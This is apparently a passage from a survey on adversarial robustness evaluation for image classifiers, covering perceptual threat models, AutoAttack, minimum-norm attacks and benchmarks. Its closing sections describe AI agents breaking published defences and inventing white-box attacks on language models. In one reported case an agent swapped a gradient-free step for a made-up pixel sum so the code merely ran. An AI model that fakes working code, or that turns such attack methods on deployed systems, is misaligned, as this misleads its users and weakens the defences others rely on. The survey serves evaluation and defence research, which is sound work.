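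About a hundred teams took part in Chen and colleagues' 2021 contest. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool hidden models, with no norm limit on the changes. The first two rounds used an automatic score that combined the success rate with LPIPS and a measure of how natural the images looked as a set. In the final, five people judged whether each successful image still showed the same thing and rated its quality.

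The two kinds of score gave different rankings. Of the eventual top five, the team GoodAdv had the fourth-highest automatic score in the second round but came second in the final. The final used new images, so the judges may not be the only reason for the difference.

The winning team used an L∞ attack. For each photograph, it attacked one group of models with budgets from 4 to 64 brightness levels and kept the smallest budget whose image also fooled a second group. A norm can therefore be a useful guide to image quality even when the rules don't require one.

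### A bound on learned distance

Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the norm with LPIPS, in what they call the neural perceptual threat model. To compute LPIPS, they run an image through a network such as AlexNet and collect the responses of its layers. At each position in a layer, they scale the responses to length 1, and they also adjust for the size of the layer. Together, these numbers form a long vector φ(x), and the distance between two images is

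d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

To test whether this distance matches what people notice, they showed participants an original and an altered image for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. The study covered seven attacks at three strengths each, with about 1,000 answers per combination. The correlation between the average LPIPS distance and the share of "different" answers was 0.94. This comparison uses averages for each attack, so an individual image with a small LPIPS distance may still look altered.

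This partly returns to the norm bound. The limit d(x, x′) ≤ ε is an L2 ball in the space of network responses, and if φ(x) were the image itself, it would be the ordinary L2 ball. Researchers can again assume that the altered image keeps the original's label, compare models at the same ε and use adversarial training. The limit also excludes entirely new images and conspicuous patches. Unlike a norm bound on pixels, it can allow small displacements and colour changes that alter many pixel values.

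The distance is harder to work with than a norm because it depends on a network. Perceptual PGD, one of two attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues propose, approximates φ as linear near the current image. If J is the Jacobian of φ and g is the gradient of the attack's loss, the best step under this approximation points along (JᵀJ)⁻¹g. Suppose there are two pixels, g is (1, 1), and φ responds four times as strongly to the second pixel as to the first. The step is then proportional to (1, 1/16), so the first pixel, which affects the learned distance less, changes 16 times as much as the second.

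Their other attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), maximises

margin(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

where margin is the lead of the strongest wrong class over the correct one. The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows steadily outside it. The attack adjusts λ much as the Carlini–Wagner attack adjusts c. It reduced every CIFAR-10 network in the comparison to an accuracy of 9.8% or less.

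### Does robustness carry over?

Laidlaw and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against one kind of attack and tested them against others. The table gives accuracy, with budgets of 8/255 in L∞ and 1 in L2. The last column gives the share of images that the network classifies correctly under all four attacks.

| Trained against | Clean | L∞ | L2 | Displacement (stAdv) | Colour (ReColorAdv) | All four |
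|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Displacement | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Colour | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% |
| All four, using the worst each time | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| Learned distance, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

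Training against norm-bounded attacks helps considerably against colour changes, but training on colour changes gives little protection against norm-bounded attacks. Training against either norm-bounded attacks or displacement gives very little protection against the other. L2 training did somewhat better on ImageNet-100, with 22.8% accuracy under displacement compared with 4.6% for L∞ training.

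Xiao and colleagues had found smaller weaknesses. Against networks trained on norm-bounded attacks, their attack, stAdv, succeeded 28% to 50% of the time, while FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack never exceeded 23%. stAdv's success rates may be lower than those in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests because it had to make the network predict a chosen class.

Training for L∞ robustness can make a network more vulnerable to other attacks. Under the full grid of rotations and shifts, Engstrom and colleagues' L∞-trained network had 1.2% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the L∞-trained network did slightly better, with 6.0% compared with 2.8%. When an attacker combined L∞ changes with rotations and shifts, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

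Perceptual adversarial training, which uses a faster version of LPA, gave the broadest protection. On ImageNet-100, it kept 32.5% accuracy against five kinds of attack together, none of them used in its training, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L∞ training. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to the learned distance, which assigns similar values to different kinds of attack when people find them about equally noticeable. In L2 or L∞, those values differ so much that training with a budget large enough to cover every attack would ruin the network's performance.

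The version that used AlexNet gave broader protection, but on CIFAR-10 its clean accuracy was 15 percentage points lower than with L∞ training, and it did much worse against L∞ attacks. The figures for displacement and colour may be too high, because Laidlaw and colleagues tested each with only one attack, whereas they used a standard set of strong attacks for L2 and L∞. The best network on ImageNet-100 had only 2.4% accuracy under LPA itself.

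Training on generated images can lower or raise a classifier's accuracy on clean images. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) found that images made by Song and colleagues' method lowered it, but cites a study in which StyleGAN images raised it.

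## From 2019: standard tests within a norm bound

Some researchers dropped the norm bound, but for most defences, researchers still claimed robustness inside a norm ball, and many of these claims were wrong. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences later shown to be ineffective.

When a paper overestimated a defence's robustness, the reason was usually a weak test. Researchers normally tested their own defences with PGD, and had to choose the loss, step size, number of steps and number of restarts. Poor choices can make the attack fail and the defence look strong. Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guidelines list ways to catch such mistakes, but Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow them could overestimate robustness. In 2020 they released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that can be run without choosing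 any settings.

### A step size that adjusts itself

Any fixed step size is a compromise. Suppose that as one pixel value changes, the loss rises to a peak at a change of 5 brightness levels, then falls. An attack with steps of 2 levels goes to 2, 4 and 6, then alternates between 4 and 6 without reaching the peak. Much smaller steps would reach it, but slowly, and on a full image the attack can settle on a poor local maximum. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss usually levels off after a few steps, so running PGD for longer does not make it much stronger.

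Their version, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of an L∞ ball. Each move combines three quarters of the new gradient step with a quarter of the previous move. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and halves the step size in either of two cases:

- Fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
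- The last check left the step size unchanged, and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step size, APGD returns to the best image found so far and searches more closely around it. The timing of the checks scales with the length of the run, so a run of 1,000 steps explores for 220 steps before the first check. The loss in a longer run rises more slowly at first but ends higher than in a shorter one.

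Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness. With cross-entropy loss, APGD did better than the best of the six on 32 networks. The average gain was small, with robust accuracy at 54.0% under APGD and 54.8% under the strongest single version of PGD. APGD's main benefit is that its step size doesn't have to be tuned for each network.

### A loss that ignores scale

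Large logits can make the gradient of cross-entropy round to zero. The Carlini–Wagner logit margin avoids this problem, but it still depends on the scale of the logits, so a defence could in principle hide its gradient by rescaling them to an extreme. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss removes the scale:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the true class has a logit of 12 and the next two classes have 9 and 4, the loss is −(12 − 9)/(12 − 4) = −0.375. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives the same loss, −300/800. If the attack raises the second logit from 9 to 11, the loss rises to −0.125, and it becomes positive when the predicted label changes.

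The denominator uses the third-largest logit because, with the second-largest, it would equal the numerator for every correctly classified image. The loss would then be −1 for all of these images, and its gradient would be zero.

In the same tests, the logit margin was a weaker attack loss than DLR on some networks, leaving up to 21 percentage points more robust accuracy, and it was never stronger by more than 5 points. DLR corrects only for scale, so it doesn't help against a defence that rounds its input, because the gradient is then zero whichever loss the attacker uses.

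AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR with a slightly different denominator, and targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. On one CIFAR-10 defence, accuracy was 48.4% after five untargeted runs and 35.9% after nine targeted runs.

### Four attacks together

AutoAttack combines:

1. APGD with cross-entropy, in a single run.
2. APGD with targeted DLR, against nine wrong classes.
3. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), also against nine wrong classes.
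4. Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores, with 5,000 queries.

The first three take 100 steps per run. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

FAB is a minimum-norm attack that Croce and Hein had developed earlier. Like DeepFool, it treats the decision boundary as flat near the current image and moves towards that boundary, but it also keeps pulling the search back towards the original image. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit at each step, which takes too much memory and computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The targeted version considers only the boundary between the true class and one other class.

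The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under each attack, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 or 0.031. "Reported" is the figure in the defence's own paper.

| Defence | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.4% | 37.3% | 38.5% | 59.1% | 36.6% |
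| Sensible adversarial training | 57.2% | 56.6% | 35.9% | 35.4% | 61.3% | 34.2% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 36.5% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

The middle three are the defences where RayS, which uses only predicted labels, had beaten PGD. APGD with the DLR loss beat RayS on all three, so these networks did have useful gradients, but cross-entropy was a poor loss for finding them.

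The last defence keeps only the strongest responses in each layer, which makes the network's output jump as the image changes. Against it, FAB failed on every image, while Square Attack, which needs no gradient, did best. Each of the four attacks failed badly on at least one network, but APGD with DLR was the most reliable. Network accuracy under APGD with DLR was never more than 12 points higher than under the best single attack. The largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy.

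AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of 49 deterministic networks. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original paper's, which came from 180 restarts of PGD.

For defences that make random choices, AutoAttack averages 20 gradients at each step and leaves out FAB. FAB's images lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random change can make the classifier label them correctly again. Croce and Hein ran this version on six randomised models, three of them at two budgets. In all nine tests it found a lower accuracy than the original paper reported, in one case 9.9% instead of 47.6%.

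Researchers sometimes shorten the test to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB on the grounds that it is much less effective, reduces the steps from 100 to 40, and uses a quarter of the test images. Its accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than the official ones.

### Adaptive attacks and RobustBench

AutoAttack applies the same four attacks to every model, so a defence can still have weaknesses that none of them exposes. Croce and Hein call it a minimal test for new defences.

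Also in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break thirteen defences published at leading conferences, although the defences' inventors had already tried such attacks. Carlini and colleagues repeat that study's point that an attacker learns more from a defence's code than from a paper's imperfect description of it.

For RobustBench, the public ranking, Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on every model and invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack warns that its result may overstate the model's robustness. RobustBench accepts only models that have mostly nonzero gradients, make no random choices and run no optimisation loop. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust.

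A recent entry shows why the ranking needs adaptive attacks too. MeanSparse, from 2024, modifies an already trained network by removing small variations in its internal features. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, RobustBench lists these figures:

| Model | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |

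MeanSparse appears to add about two percentage points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack. APGD combined with BPDA, which replaces the non-smooth operation with a smooth one on the backward pass, removes the whole gain, and the modified network ranks second.

Other defences have lost much more accuracy. "Ensemble everything everywhere", also from 2024, combines predictions from several layers and image resolutions. It reported high accuracy under AutoAttack, but other researchers broke it with an adaptive attack and found that its randomness and its way of combining predictions had masked the gradients.

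*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences that clean images of web-shop pages before an AI agent reads them. Against a less informed attacker, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. Under an attack designed to pass through the cleaning step, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1%, respectively. The test used only 60 pages, but sample size alone can't explain drops this large.

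#### How robust are the best models?

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* lists a very large network that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024 as the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench. It keeps about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at the L∞ budget of 8/255. The best model in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests kept 59.5%, and the original PGD-trained network kept 44.0%.

The only L∞ model for ImageNet in the main 2020 tests had a robust accuracy of 27.6% at 4/255. At the same bound, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 62.12% for a large vision transformer with MeanSparse, which classifies 78.80% of unaltered images correctly. The 62.12% was measured with AutoAttack, so an adaptive attack might lower it, as one did on CIFAR-100.

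Even the leading CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about a quarter of the images when attacked within a norm bound small enough that most changes are hard to see.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher figure, 76.63% on CIFAR-10, for a randomised network trained without adversarial examples. The test used AutoAttack's version for randomised models, which averages 20 gradients at each step. This is weaker evidence than the 74%, because averaging is a general remedy for randomness and the attack was not designed for this network. RobustBench's rule against randomness would also exclude the network.

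### Minimum-norm attacks in a single run

AutoAttack gives robust accuracy at one budget, so an evaluator has to run it again at every budget to draw a robustness curve. A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve at once because it finds a distance from each image to an adversarial example. The Carlini–Wagner attack is a minimum-norm attack, but it is slow because it repeats the optimisation for many values of the constant c.

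DDN (decoupled direction and norm), which Rony and colleagues introduced in 2018, is an L2 attack that needs only one run. At each step, it moves the image along the gradient and then rescales the perturbation to match a temporary budget. DDN shrinks this budget by a small percentage if the model misclassifies the current image and enlarges it otherwise. The gradient therefore sets only the direction, and the attack needs no constant to balance distance against loss.

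FMN (fast minimum-norm), from 2021, extends this idea to L0, L1, L2 and L∞. Until it finds its first adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary as DeepFool does. It then shrinks the budget below the smallest successful perturbation after each success and enlarges it after each failure.

Suppose the true minimum is 0.4, the first budget is 0.5, and each change is 10%. If the gradient steps find an adversarial example whenever one exists, the search goes as follows:

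| Step | Budget | Misclassified? | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | yes | shrink |
| 2 | 0.450 | yes | shrink |
| 3 | 0.405 | yes | shrink |
| 4 | 0.365 | no | grow |
| 5 | 0.401 | yes | shrink |
| 6 | 0.361 | no | grow |

The budget soon comes close to 0.4 but then keeps crossing it. FMN reduces the percentage as the run goes on, so the changes get smaller. It returns the smallest perturbation that worked.

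L0 is harder, because the number of changed entries has no useful slope. σ-zero, from 2024, replaces the count with a smooth approximation:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as only 0.09. The sum therefore approximates the number of substantial changes but, unlike a count, has a useful gradient. After each step, σ-zero also resets every change below a threshold to zero. If the image fools the model, σ-zero raises the threshold to remove more changes. Otherwise, it lowers the threshold. Unlike JSMA, σ-zero can restore an entry it has changed.

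No single attack is best in every test. In Shirian and colleagues' L1 tests without a cap, FMN fooled an ImageNet vision transformer on 76.0% of images, while APGD fooled it on 63.5%. On one CIFAR-100 network, APGD did better, succeeding on 97.4% of images compared with 92.2% for FMN.

### Scoring an attack

AttackBench, the benchmark in which DeepFool scored poorly, bases its scores on the smallest perturbation that any attack finds for each image. The sizes of these perturbations form the best known robustness curve for the model.

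The optimality score of an attack depends on the area under its own robustness curve. A strong attack needs smaller perturbations, so its curve falls sooner and has less area beneath it. Let ε_min be the budget at which the best known curve reaches zero, and let ρ₀ be the model's ordinary accuracy. The score is

(ρ₀ · ε_min − attack's area) / (ρ₀ · ε_min − best known area)

It is 1 if the attack matches the best known curve everywhere and 0 if it finds nothing within ε_min. For example, suppose a model classifies three images correctly and two attacks find these distances:

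| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Here ε_min is 0.6. The area under a curve up to 0.6 equals the average distance, with distances above 0.6 counted as 0.6. The areas are 0.433 for A, 0.467 for B and 0.4 for the best known curve. A scores (0.6 − 0.433)/(0.6 − 0.4) = 0.83, and B scores 0.67. Running both attacks and keeping the smaller distance for each image scores 1.

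The score compares attacks only with one another. If every attack misses the true minimum on an image, the best of them still receives the maximum score.

### Adversarial Frontiers: choosing a team of attacks

Scionis and colleagues used this score to decide how to combine attacks. They started with seven minimum-norm attacks: DDN, FMN, σ-zero, a new version of APGD that uses FMN's changing budget, and three that adjust the weight on the misclassification condition during a single run. Most could restart from random points, and all could target each of the nine most likely wrong classes.

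Their procedure begins with no attacks. At each stage, it gives more computation to whichever attack would then improve the average score most per extra query. It stops when it has used a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. As in AttackBench, a query is one forward or backward pass through the model, so 12,000 queries amount to about 6,000 gradient steps. These queries are not equivalent to requests to an online service, which would return no gradients.

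In L0, σ-zero received 8,500 of the 12,000 queries. The new APGD received the most in L1 and L∞. DDN received none in L2, which suggests the other attacks had made it redundant.

Scionis and colleagues chose the combinations using 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others. The table compares the 12,000-query combinations with AutoAttack on those 13. The scores are averages out of 100, and the last two columns count the models on which the combination did at least as well as AutoAttack.

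| Norm | AutoAttack's score | Combination's score | At least as good over the whole curve | At least as good at the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 13 | 10 |
| L2 | 97.1 | 99.6 | 12 | 13 |
| L∞ | 99.2 | 99.6 | 10 | 5 |

The advantage is clearest in L2, where the combination also lowered robust accuracy at the usual budget by an average of 1.5 points. AutoAttack was slightly stronger, by an average of 0.2 points, in L∞ at the usual budget, which is the setting where most researchers use it.

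AutoAttack does not produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and connected the results with straight lines. Small differences over the whole curve therefore mean little, because the lines only approximate the curve between those budgets.

Computation is harder to compare because AutoAttack's queries produce one point on the curve, while the combination's 12,000 queries produce the whole curve. AutoAttack also stops working on an image once it succeeds, so its average on the 13 L∞ models ranged from 192 to 6,691 queries per image. In L2, even the 4,000-query combination matched or beat AutoAttack's score on 12 of the 13 models.

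The combinations can't replace AutoAttack for every defence. All seven attacks follow gradients, so a defence that hides its gradients could look stronger than it is, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge. AutoAttack is less exposed to this problem because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

#### Ranking models without choosing a budget

Model rankings depend on the perturbation budget. As the budget changed, 17 CIFAR-10 models moved by five or more places under the L2 norm, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places under L∞.

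Scionis and colleagues instead score each model by the area under its whole curve. They divide this by the area for an imaginary model that resists attacks on each image as well as the best real model does. The table gives the scores out of 100 for five CIFAR-10 models. The first four have the highest score in the norm they were trained for.

| Trained against | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
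| L0 | 72.2 | 17.3 | 19.9 | 13.5 |
| L1 | 63.4 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 43.3 |
| L2 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| L∞ | 36.0 | 25.5 | 54.2 | 87.7 |
| L1, L2 and L∞ | 64.6 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 45.6 |

The best model against L∞ attacks does badly against L1 attacks, while the best model against L1 attacks does well in every norm except L∞. Training against three norms together did not give the best result in any of them. The models also differ in size and training data, which may explain some of these results.

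Two models can have the same area under the curve even if one resists small changes better and the other resists large ones better, so someone who cares about a particular budget needs the curve itself.

The method can also save computation. More queries can only lower a model's measured curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older model's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can stop. This does not quite prove that the new model is less robust, because a stronger attack might lower the older model's curve too.

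### Can AI agents break defences?

Adaptive attacks take an expert's time, which is one reason so many defences are not tested with one. AutoAdvExBench measures whether AI agents can carry out such attacks unaided. It contains 51 implementations of published defences from 46 papers, and 24 simplified ones from an online course on evaluating robustness.

The agent can use the defence's code, its paper and 1,000 images. It has to return altered images within the usual L∞ budget, and succeeds if they reduce the model's accuracy to less than half its normal level. A program can check this. The agent works through four steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model in the March 2025 version, and the table shows how many of the 51 published defences it got through at each step.

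| Step | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defence and obtain class probabilities | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Attack it with FGSM | 13 |
| Attack it with repeated gradient steps | 11 |

Most failures came before the attack itself. The agents tested could not break any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that version lacked. In another case, an agent replaced a step that had no gradient with a made-up step that added up the pixels. The code then ran, but the gradient was useless. When a defence masked its gradients, the agents never found the right remedy.

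Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, the version published later that year, report higher success rates:

| Agent | Simplified defences | Published defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the simplified code, but the newer one broke more than twice as many published defences. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current agents would probably do better. The benchmark includes a few adversarially trained models. Perhaps no attack can halve the accuracy of the strongest ones, so even a perfect agent might not reach 100%.

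A successful attack in the benchmark doesn't always refute the original paper, since Carlini and colleagues may have simplified a defence or run it with poor settings. The agents could also have seen published attacks on some of the defences during training. This probably made little difference in the March version, because giving an agent the attack paper did not significantly improve its results.

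Agents can also invent general attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), they repeatedly changed an attack and measured the result, which produced white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The same approach could work for images, where success is just as easy to measure.
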